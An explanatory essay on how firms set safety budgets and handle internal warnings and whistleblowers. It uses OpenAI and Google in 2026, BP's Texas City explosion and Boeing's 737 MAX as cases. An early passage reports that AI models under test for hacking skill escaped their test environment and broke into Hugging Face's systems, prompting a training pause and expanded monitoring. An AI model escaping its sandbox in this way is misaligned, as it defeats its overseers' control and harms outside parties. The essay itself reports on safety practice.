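# Safety spending, ethics review and whistleblowing in AI and industrial firms

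## What a safety budget is and why a firm may underspend on it

A safety budget is the money, staff, computing power and time that a firm reserves for preventing harm, and it includes the right to delay a product. Oil refiners, aircraft makers and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all need one because their accidents can hurt people who had no say in the risk. All of these resources could also be used for production. An engineer who inspects pipes could work on raising output instead, and the computers that run safety tests could train the next product. People within firms therefore argue over how much to reserve, and when managers cut the budget or overrule a warning, an employee sometimes reports it to a regulator or the press.

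### Money, staff, compute and time

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, drew on all four in the summer of 2026. In July, models that it was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its response. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Engineers rebuilt the research environments, at what the company called "great cost". OpenAI also expanded the automated monitoring of its models, which uses compute, the processing capacity that developers need to train, test and run AI models.

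OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models, which is less than 20% of the company's total compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for it. Outside experts put the compute cost of investigating the break-in at $4m to $15m, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, though only OpenAI knows the real figure.

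Outsiders seldom get even this much information. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending, estimated that OpenAI's rival Anthropic spent $9.7bn in 2025: $4.1bn on compute for research and development, $2.7bn on compute for serving customers and $2.9bn on staff. The breakdown doesn't list safety separately. Safety researchers' salaries are included in the staff figure and the cost of their experiments in the compute figure, so outsiders trying to tell whether a developer has cut its safety budget usually have to rely on headcounts, organisation charts and what former employees say.

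### The alignment tax

In AI, safety work can make the product itself perform worse. This lost performance, along with any extra cost or delay from making the system safe, is called the alignment tax. Alignment is work to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of the alignment tax to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues on whether aligned models are weaker than unaligned ones.

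*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax exactly for reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. The tax is the drop in the model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance held steady or rose. A model that solved 80% of a set of problems before the training and 76% after would have a tax of four percentage points.

Such drops do occur. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models for reasoning made them less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored their safety but weakened their reasoning. But the size of the loss depends on the method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data and reported only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of the alignment tax, and expects developers to adopt low-tax techniques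 more readily. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and warns against assuming that a loss is unavoidable. A developer that cites the alignment tax as a reason to do less therefore needs to say which technique it tried and how large the tax was.

### Ethics review, internal reporting and whistleblowing

A budget pays for finding hazards. Acting on them requires a procedure, or a person willing to speak up.

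Ethics review is an internal procedure for examining a project for possible harm and approving, changing or stopping it. The firm sets up the review and decides which projects undergo it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. The company concedes there that its safety requirements slow its releases.

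Internal reporting is when an employee raises a concern with managers, a hotline or the board. Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the firm. The two overlap. A memo to the board about falsified test results is both, while a letter to a regulator about the same results is only whistleblowing. Either can lead to retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or harassment as punishment for the report. Whether a given dismissal was retaliation is often disputed. According to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote to the company's internal oversight groups that they had lost their jobs for putting safety first, and OpenAI denied any connection.

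### The firm's calculation

Suppose an accident would do damage D, and its yearly probability p falls as the firm spends more on safety, though each extra dollar reduces p by less than the one before. The expected yearly loss is p × D, and an extra dollar is worth spending if it lowers that loss by more than a dollar. For society, D includes everyone's losses, but a firm that considers only its profits counts just the share s that it will bear itself. It therefore stops spending earlier, when the next dollar would still prevent 1/s dollars of expected harm to society, or five dollars if the firm bears a fifth of the damage.

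In a hypothetical case, a safety programme costs $5m a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1bn accident from 2% to 1%. Expected damage falls from $20m a year to $10m, so the programme saves society twice what it costs. But the firm would bear only $200m of the damage from an accident, so its own expected loss falls by only $2m a year, from $4m to $2m. The firm drops the programme. It has calculated correctly and broken no rule, but the programme costs it more than it saves. It would keep the programme on financial grounds only if it expected to bear at least $500m of the damage.

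A firm's share of the losses can be small for several reasons. The firm may be unable to pay. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), on the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), notes that the harm could exceed a developer's capacity to compensate the victims. A firm with $200m in assets cannot pay $1bn in damages, even if a court orders it to. Victims may also be unable to show who harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, argues that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of sexual images made of a person without their consent, where much of the harm falls on the victim. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about leaks of personal data, which hurt the individual far more than the firm and cannot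 be fully reversed.

Customers could in principle correct this by paying more for safer products. But if buyers cannot find out how likely a failure is or how much it would cost, a firm earns nothing extra by preventing it, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains. Product liability law and safety regulation exist partly to address this problem. Liability makes the firm bear more of the damage, and regulation can require the safety programme regardless of how much the firm bears.

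A firm's place in the supply chain also affects how much it spends on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that put a chatbot in front of their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the loss rather than the provider. The provider profits from a safer model only through the access fee it negotiates, which captures part of the benefit, so it may underinvest. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of their industry as a whole. This is probably because, in Tsoy's model, an agency with lower accident costs expands at its rivals' expense, so some of its gain is their loss. The paper covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophes.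 Its results are a good reason to doubt that competition always erodes safety, but they have little bearing on the $1bn accident or on developers who race each other to release first.

### Why experience corrects the error slowly

When accidents are rare, a firm that has cut safety spending too far usually does not find out. After the firm in the example drops its programme, the yearly risk is 2%, and the chance of three years without an accident is 0.98³, or 94%. Had it kept the programme, the chance would have been 97%, so three years without an accident are likely in either case. A manager who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should, after those three years, put the odds at about 51 to 49 in favour of the lower one. She would need about 108 years without an accident to reach odds of three to one.

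The savings, by contrast, appear in the accounts every year and total $15m over the same three years. A manager who makes the cut and leaves after three years has a 94% chance of having the savings on her record and no accident. If her bonus is 1% of costs saved, she collects $150,000, and her successor has to deal with any later accident. A bonus tied to output creates a similar incentive, because time spent on checks reduces production. Production pressure is pressure on staff to meet output, cost or schedule targets when doing so conflicts with safe practice.

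Managers can leave well before three years. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that the head of that team moved to other work at the company after about five months, and that OpenAI's chief revenue officer announced her departure eight months into her job. This was one company in a turbulent year, and the account doesn't suggest that either of them traded safety for personal gain. But it does suggest that few managers stay long enough to see the results of a decision about a 1% or 2% risk.

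The argument so far rests on theory and arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also concluded, from economics, that firms may systematically underinvest in safety when a long time separates an action from its consequences. It acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, but cited empirical studies in other fields as cause for concern.

### When a cut is reasonable

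The same arithmetic can justify a cut. If the $5m programme lowered the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, society would gain $1m a year and lose $5m, and the firm would be right to spend the money elsewhere. If the firm stood to bear $600m of the damage, the original programme would pay for itself, so the firm would have a financial reason to fund it even without regulation or ethical concern.

Even the largest estimates of what safety work is worth depend on whether the work succeeds, which is uncertain. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculated what a society should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. His rough rule multiplies three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending (0.01, meaning that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%), the size of the risk (1%), and the value of a person's remaining life relative to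 a year's consumption (about 180, based on the $10m that American agencies use for a life). The product, 1.8%, is roughly the share of national income that the rule supports spending. Fuller simulations gave an average above 8%. However, Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending did nothing to reduce it. Jones's figures therefore support much more spending on average, but they don't justify any particular programme.

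Reorganisations are harder to judge than plain cuts. When OpenAI dissolved the team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also scattered their safety or responsibility staff. The companies all argued that the work should be spread across the firm rather than confined to one team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in the firm's decisions.

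In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work would get "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics responded, in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. The Next Web also noted that separate teams have a weakness, because their warnings can pile up unread and the people who write the assessments may be far from the people who build the models.

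Engineers close to a model will see more of its faults, so the companies seem to have the better argument about finding hazards. The critics are more persuasive about stopping a launch, because a reviewer whose boss is responsible for the release date has a harder time saying no. A firm could address both points by placing its testers among the engineers and leaving the power to delay a launch with someone outside the product's chain of command.

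### Telling a harmful cut from a reorganisation

A natural first step is to compare the four resources before and after the change: spending, safety staff, their compute, and the days they get for testing before a release. A large fall in any of them, without a fall in the hazards, is evidence of a cut, whatever the firm calls it. Steady figures are weaker evidence that nothing was cut, because a team can keep all its people and still lose influence.

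In April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that responsibility teams would move into Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026, the company was preparing to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, nearer to its lobbyists. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported internal worries that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, the team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. If the team keeps its people, compute and access to DeepMind's models after the move, Google will not have cut its resources, but the worry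 about independence would remain, because headcount doesn't measure independence.

To judge how a firm handles safety, one has to know who can delay a product, to whom that person reports, and whether anyone has used that power lately. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. The Next Web pointed out that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Whether a "team" still exists is therefore mostly a question of wording. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, and it has since held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. These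 facts are more informative. They are evidence that some people at OpenAI can stop work, though they do not show whether the old structure would have acted sooner.

Proving that a cut caused harm takes still more evidence. In the worked example, suppose an accident happens in the year after the firm drops its programme. The risk would have been half as large with the programme, so on the figures alone there is about an even chance that the programme would have prevented the accident. Only details of the case can make the link more certain: a recorded hazard, a check that would have caught it, a decision to cancel that check, and an accident caused by the same hazard.

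## BP: cost targets before the Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, explosions and a fire at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP had acquired the refinery, its largest, when it merged with the American oil company Amoco in 1999. Between the merger and the explosion, BP's leaders twice set the refinery a target of cutting part of its budget by 25%. There is unusually direct documentary evidence on whether those cuts contributed to the deaths. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, drew on more than 30,000 documents and 370 interviews for its final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

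### The accident

The accident began in a unit that made high-octane ingredients for petrol. Its 170-foot distillation tower separated a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts, and operators were restarting it after a month of maintenance. The startup procedure required liquid to flow out of the bottom of the tower as more came in. After a mix-up over where the product should go, the operator at the control board kept the outlet valve closed. Liquid flowed into the tower for more than three hours without any flowing out.

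His instruments gave him little chance of noticing that the tower was overfilling. The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet and falling, when the liquid had reached 158 feet. One high-level alarm had gone off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but crews often filled the tower past that point during startups. A separately wired backup alarm never sounded. The glass on the side of the tower for checking the level had been too dirty inside to use for several years. The control system displayed the flows into and out of the unit on different screens.

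At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the added pressure opened three relief valves. The valves discharged for six minutes into a blowdown drum, which catches emergency releases. The drum and its stack could hold about 22,800 gallons, compared with 154,800 for the tower. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the top of the stack and evaporated into a flammable cloud. An idling pickup truck probably ignited it.

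All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around temporary trailers. BP had placed trailers as close as 121 feet to the drum to support maintenance on a neighbouring unit. For two years, BP had used a safety review before such startups that required managers to confirm that everyone who wasn't needed had left the area. The coordinator responsible did not know that the review applied to this startup, so nobody carried it out.

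### From the first target to the second

Amoco had been cutting costs for years before BP took over. In 2002, BP analysts found that the refinery's fixed costs (those that don't vary with output, such as pay, training and routine maintenance) had fallen 52% between 1992 and 1999. They also found that total maintenance spending had fallen 41% over the same period.

In 1999, after the merger, BP's chief executive set a target for each business unit to cut its cash costs by at least 25% from their 1998 level by 2001. The head of refining told his executives that this was more a directive than a loose target. One refinery manager thought the cut would be unsafe after those of the 1990s and refused to make it in full. Texas City came close to the target within a year, cutting its costs by 23% after inflation. The refinery also cut capital spending on safe operation and on compliance with health,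 safety and environmental law by $33m, or 45%.

Between 1998 and 2004, BP halved the training budget for its Texas City refinery and nearby plants from $2.8m to $1.4m, and cut the training staff from 28 to eight. Computer-based lessons replaced much of the classroom teaching. The training department's head called this a decision to minimise costs. From 2000 the department pressed for simulators so that operators could practise handling rare and dangerous situations, but it did not get them. BP did not train its control-board operators in the hazards of overfilling a tower.

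The refinery also merged two control-board jobs into one in 1999. By 2005 a single operator was watching three units, which by BP's own assessment took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift during normal operation. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second operator for startups, and a supervisor repeated the request for more staff in November 2004. On the day of the explosion there was still only one operator, who had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days. The one supervisor on duty who knew the unit left that morning for a family emergency, and BP sent no qualified replacement.

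Senior managers knew that the equipment was deteriorating. In 2002 a new site director found the refinery "in complete decline" and, after consulting managers in London, ordered a study. The study found more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years, warned of a major accident and recommended $235m of extra maintenance spending. A follow-up analysis attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance. But in October 2002 BP's vice-president for refining told the refineries that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The manager of the part of the refinery where the explosion later occurred ordered further savings, including a stop to new training courses.

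In late 2004, BP set a second 25% target for the 2005 budget, this time proposing to cut capital spending, including money for keeping the plant safe. Texas City's manager argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of the money restored. The refinery had just made more than $1bn in profit, the most of any BP refinery.

### Why the drum had no flare

A flare system collects liquid in a vessel large enough to hold it and burns off the remaining gas. The blowdown drum, a design from the 1950s, released gas unburned into the air. Amoco's safety standard, which BP kept, prohibited new drums of this type and required old ones to be replaced during major modifications. Between 1994 and 2004 the unit's drum was involved in eight serious incidents, including two fires. Flammable vapour gathered at or near ground level in six of the eight.

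Amoco passed up the first opportunities to replace the unit's blowdown system. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, cited a similar system elsewhere in the refinery as unsafe. Amoco argued that the design met industry standards, and OSHA withdrew the citation. In 1993 Amoco declined to fund a $400m project that would have replaced all the refinery's blowdown stacks and process sewers. In 1997 it replaced the unit's drum and stack with new ones of much the same kind. BP managers later said that the requirement for a flare did not apply to like-for-like replacements, but the Chemical Safety Board found no such exemption in the standard.

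BP also had a chance to connect the older unit to a flare in early 2002, when it was building one for a neighbouring unit. The engineers asked whether to make the flare's pipe wide enough to serve both units. A narrower pipe would save $150,000. The refinery manager chose the narrower pipe, citing financial pressure and uncertainty about future regulation, and wrote that the project should "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The $150,000 was only the difference in price between the two pipes, and connecting the older unit, with a vessel big enough for a large spill, would have cost more.

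Later that year BP began a project called Clean Streams, whose long-term aims included eliminating blowdown stacks. The team considered connecting the drum to a flare but had no up-to-date study of the unit's relief valves. Budget cuts had delayed that study until at least the end of 2004. Meanwhile the project's estimated cost rose from $6m to $89m. In April 2003 managers narrowed its goal to meeting the legal limit on benzene waste, which they could do without changing the drum.

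The American Petroleum Institute's guide to pressure relief made this easier to defend, because its list of 16 causes of excess pressure did not include overfilling a vessel. But BP's managers did not follow the company's own standard, which was stricter.

### Injury rates and process safety

Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions. BP mostly measured something else: how often workers got hurt. The standard American injury rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year:

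injury rate = (recordable cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The rate is the number of cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is what 100 people work in a year. At a site with 1,800 full-time workers, each case adds about 0.06 to the rate. BP counted a death as one case, so three deaths would add 0.17, the same as three minor injuries that met the recording rules. A large leak of flammable vapour that hurt nobody would not raise the rate.

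A refinery's injury rate can fall while the danger of an explosion grows, as happened at Texas City. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their best injury rate ever to BP's head of refining. Yet leaks and other losses of containment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery ranked last among 29 on the Gulf Coast for the share of time its equipment was available to run. In March 2004, after managers had put off an inspection, a corroded furnace pipe burst and caused a $30m fire. Two other accidents that year killed three workers.

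The refinery's staff bonus reinforced the error. Cost measures determined half of the bonus, and the injury rate, the only safety measure, determined a tenth. Until 2003 the formula had also included the share of process safety tasks completed on time. According to the refinery's process safety manager, on-time completion declined after BP removed this measure. It fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

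British regulators had already investigated accidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, and concluded that the company needed separate measures for major hazards. BP's leaders circulated the lessons but did not make sure that the refineries acted on them. OSHA could also overlook major hazards, because it chose sites for inspection largely by their injury rates. CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight* reported that the agency had inspected process safety at Texas City only once, despite several fatal accidents there over 30 years.

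### What employees told managers

BP's managers had a better source of information than the injury rate. In late 2004 the head of the refinery hired the Telos Group, a consultancy, to assess the plant's safety culture. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and delivered its report in January 2005. Employees named production pressure, lack of time and understaffing as the major causes of accidents. The consultants described "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment.

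One explanation given for the neglect was that injuries counted against a manager straight away, whereas the results of skimping on equipment might arrive on "someone else's watch". The refinery had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003.

The refinery's head accepted the findings. In February 2005 his team presented them to two BP vice-presidents, described the condition of the equipment and the size of the new budget cut, and asked for another $41m in the following year's budget. On 15 March the refinery's safety plan included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Two days later the refinery's head sent supervisors a summary of the survey. He added that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever", and thanked them for work that had persuaded BP to raise everyone's bonus. The explosion came six days later. BP's vice-president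 for refining safety said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving.

### Did the cuts cause the explosion?

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting, a failure to invest and production pressure from BP's top executives had impaired process safety at the refinery. At the Board's urging, BP set up a panel led by the former US Secretary of State James Baker. In *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007), the panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety projects to save money, but it believed that BP had not always provided enough resources for strong process safety.

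The conclusions are compatible, because an executive who orders every refinery to cut costs by a quarter can damage safety without intending to. The panel also had a different task from the Board. It reviewed all five of BP's American refineries, and its charter barred it from assigning blame or duplicating the Board's search for the causes of the explosion. The panel's finding doesn't settle BP's motives, and it isn't evidence that the cuts were harmless.

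BP's spending figures are a partial defence. Total maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, and an industry benchmark showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. However, a significant part of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. A plant with years of postponed repairs can spend more than its competitors and still be in worse condition. BP's managers nevertheless took the benchmark as a reason to cut maintenance spending, and in 2004 they adopted a goal of reducing it by 25%.

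According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006), BP's own investigation also found several root causes in the company's systems, as well as four critical factors without which the accident would not have happened.

Cost was clearly one reason the flare was missing. The hazard was on record and a company standard prescribed a flare, but managers rejected or narrowed the projects that might have provided one, mainly because of cost. A properly sized system would probably have contained or burned the release even after the mistakes in the control room. But Amoco bears much of the responsibility for the missing flare, because it installed the replacement drum two years before BP's first 25% target.

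The case that better staffing and training would have helped is good but less certain. A second operator with time to compare the flows in and out might have caught the error, but he might also have trusted the faulty gauge, as everyone else on the crew did. Most earlier startups had pushed the level above the gauge's range, so the crew had reason to think a high reading was normal.

Some failures had little to do with the budget. Under production pressure, supervisors who knew that the level gauge needed repair decided that the maintenance schedule left too little time for it, and one of them stopped technicians from finishing the alarm checks because the unit was about to start. Staff had also marked the hazard analysis for the trailers' location as complete without doing a serious one. Moving the trailers would have cost little compared with a flare and would probably have saved most or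 all of the 15 people who died.

The 2005 cut probably contributed least, because it had been in force for less than three months and the drum, the single operator and the weak training all predated it. It matters mainly because it shows that BP's leaders were willing to cut costs again after three deaths and repeated warnings. The earlier cuts made an accident more likely and removed defences that could have limited it, though no single cut can account for the explosion.

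### The savings and the bill

The Chemical Safety Board put the financial losses at more than $1.5bn. OSHA found 301 wilful violations of the most serious kind, and BP paid a $21m fine, then the largest in the agency's history. The fine was smaller than the $33m the refinery had cut from safety-related and legally required capital spending in 1999 alone. By itself, it would have done little to deter a manager looking for savings.

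The total loss of $1.5bn equals about 45 years of savings at $33m a year. If the refinery had saved $33m every year, the cut would have paid off only if it raised the yearly chance of such an accident by less than 2.2 percentage points, before placing any value on the lives lost. Nobody can say exactly how much the cuts raised the risk, but the refinery's managers had no good basis for assuming the increase was that small, because they had not formally reviewed how the cost-cutting strategy would affect safety.

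Some individual savings look even worse when compared with the loss. BP cut the training budget by $1.4m a year, less than a thousandth of the loss. Even Clean Streams, which covered far more than one drum, was estimated to cost $89m, about 6% of the loss. The head of training wrote in 2006 that, for what the accident would cost, BP could have given every unit at the refinery several simulators.

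### What BP changed

BP promised to carry out the Baker panel's ten recommendations, which included better measures of process safety, clearer accountability for managers and monitoring by BP's board, as Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel* (2007) and Reliable Plant reported. Baker and colleagues noted that BP had already committed significant money and staff since the accident and planned to increase funding and hiring at its American refineries. They called this a major commitment, if taken at face value.

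After the explosion, another fire at Texas City caused $30m of damage in July 2005, and a further accident caused $2m in August. Both happened too soon to be a fair test of the reforms.

A later accident at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, is more troubling. In 2007 the panel found that Toledo, Texas City and Whiting, in Indiana, all lacked trust and open communication between managers and workers. It saw signs of improvement at the other two but reported none at Toledo. Years later, when the refinery was operating as BP-Husky Toledo, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caused a fatal fire there. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of Texas City, notes that the agency cited the 2005 explosion in its final report on the Toledo fire. The fire is evidence against the idea that BP's reforms lasted everywhere, though one accident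 cannot show that they failed across the company.

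## Boeing: production schedules and employees who reported defects

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. While BP had let an old refinery decay, Boeing made its main decisions while designing a new aircraft, and it cut back mostly on pilot training and time.

The most detailed account of those decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements of motive therefore warrant caution, but most of its important facts come from Boeing's own emails and presentations,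 or from interviews with the managers who ran the programme.

### An aircraft that needed no simulator training

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, to switch to the MAX after a short computer course (Level B training), without simulator training. Simulators were expensive and scarce. In January 2020, American Airlines still had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots.

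In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX. Boeing would owe Southwest $1m for each aircraft delivered if pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. It would also reimburse some training costs if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, required a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders in early 2017 and options on another 191, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200m and nearly $400m on this contract alone.

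The FAA was responsible for deciding what training pilots needed, and it did not make even a provisional decision until August 2016. Boeing had announced in a press release two years earlier that pilots would not need a simulator course. Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, called Level B training a "design objective". He and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told the committee that they knew little or nothing of the Southwest contract. That may be true, but the training goal influenced the design whether or not engineers knew its value to Boeing.

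Synthetic airspeed is a computed speed that helps crews spot a faulty reading. When an engineer proposed it for the MAX in 2013, a Boeing technical pilot warned that making it standard would probably jeopardise Level B training. Another engineer later alleged that managers had rejected the idea three times because of cost and training. Leverkuhn said he had not heard of the proposal. He also said Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft didn't require them.

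Boeing also saved on testing. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from the repeat tests that check whether changes to an aircraft's electronics have broken anything, and it considered cutting 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

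### Software that relied on one sensor

The MAX had larger engines than the NG, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Sensors on either side of the fuselage measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the aircraft can stall. When MCAS received a high reading, it moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the two sensors, so a fault in that sensor could activate it.

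Boeing had early evidence that MCAS was dangerous. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

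In March 2016 Teal and Leverkuhn approved a change that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Teal said that when he approved the redesign he did not know about the single sensor or the test pilot's slow response.

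Crews should at least have had an alert when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing complained to its supplier that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, because the software enabled it only on those with an optional display. Boeing planned to fix the problem in 2020. By the time of the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert and had not told the airlines or the FAA.

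### How far the training goal caused the crashes

A mechanic fitted a faulty sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The following day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

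The two Lion Air flights are good evidence that knowing what to do could save the aircraft. They don't prove that a simulator session would have been enough, since the third pilot also had the advantage of not having to fly. But a session on MCAS failure would have shown crews the problem before they faced it with passengers on board, and Boeing's wish to avoid such sessions gave it a reason to play down MCAS to the FAA. The link between Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training and the pilots' ignorance is therefore strong. The evidence that Boeing chose a single sensor to save money is weaker. The committee attributes that choice mainly to Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly correct a malfunction, though cost pressure made it easier not to question it.

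Boeing and the FAA both pointed to the pilots' performance and suggested that the certification had complied with FAA rules. Lion Air and its mechanic were also at fault. Investigators rejected the photographs meant to document the sensor's repair because they showed a different aircraft. But the Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, and Boeing's own test pilot had struggled in the simulator. In January 2020 Boeing dropped its original goal of avoiding simulator training and recommended it for all MAX pilots.

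### Employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing these employees were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests when checking designs.

Boeing surveyed these representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure (about 200 people, if that share applies to all 520), and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Four-fifths of those who reported pressure had experienced it more than once. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be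 lower, but even 20% would have been a serious warning about a system that relied on independent judgement.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, replied at a hearing that 97% of employees in the survey understood the process for reporting pressure. That is compatible with the other figures, because an employee can know how to report a problem and still be afraid to. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, said the company trained managers in how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited its response.

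The information did not always reach the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the test pilot's slow response, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Not every such failure to report broke a rule. The FAA had a similar problem among its own staff. In a draft survey from 2020, 34% of respondents named fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report safety issues.

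### Ed Pierson's request to stop the line

Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer, was a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, which assembled the MAX. In the summer of 2018 the factory was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52. On 9 June he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. Pierson wrote that 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside the factory, that the workforce was exhausted, and that schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass established processes. He added that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. He recommended temporarily shutting down the line so that workers could safely finish the aircraft standing outside.

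Campbell answered the next morning that quality came before schedule and that managers were trying to give people time off. Arranging a meeting took more than five weeks and another email. Pierson later testified that when he told Campbell the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." In a later email, Campbell said he was already acting on the concerns but listed no specific measures.

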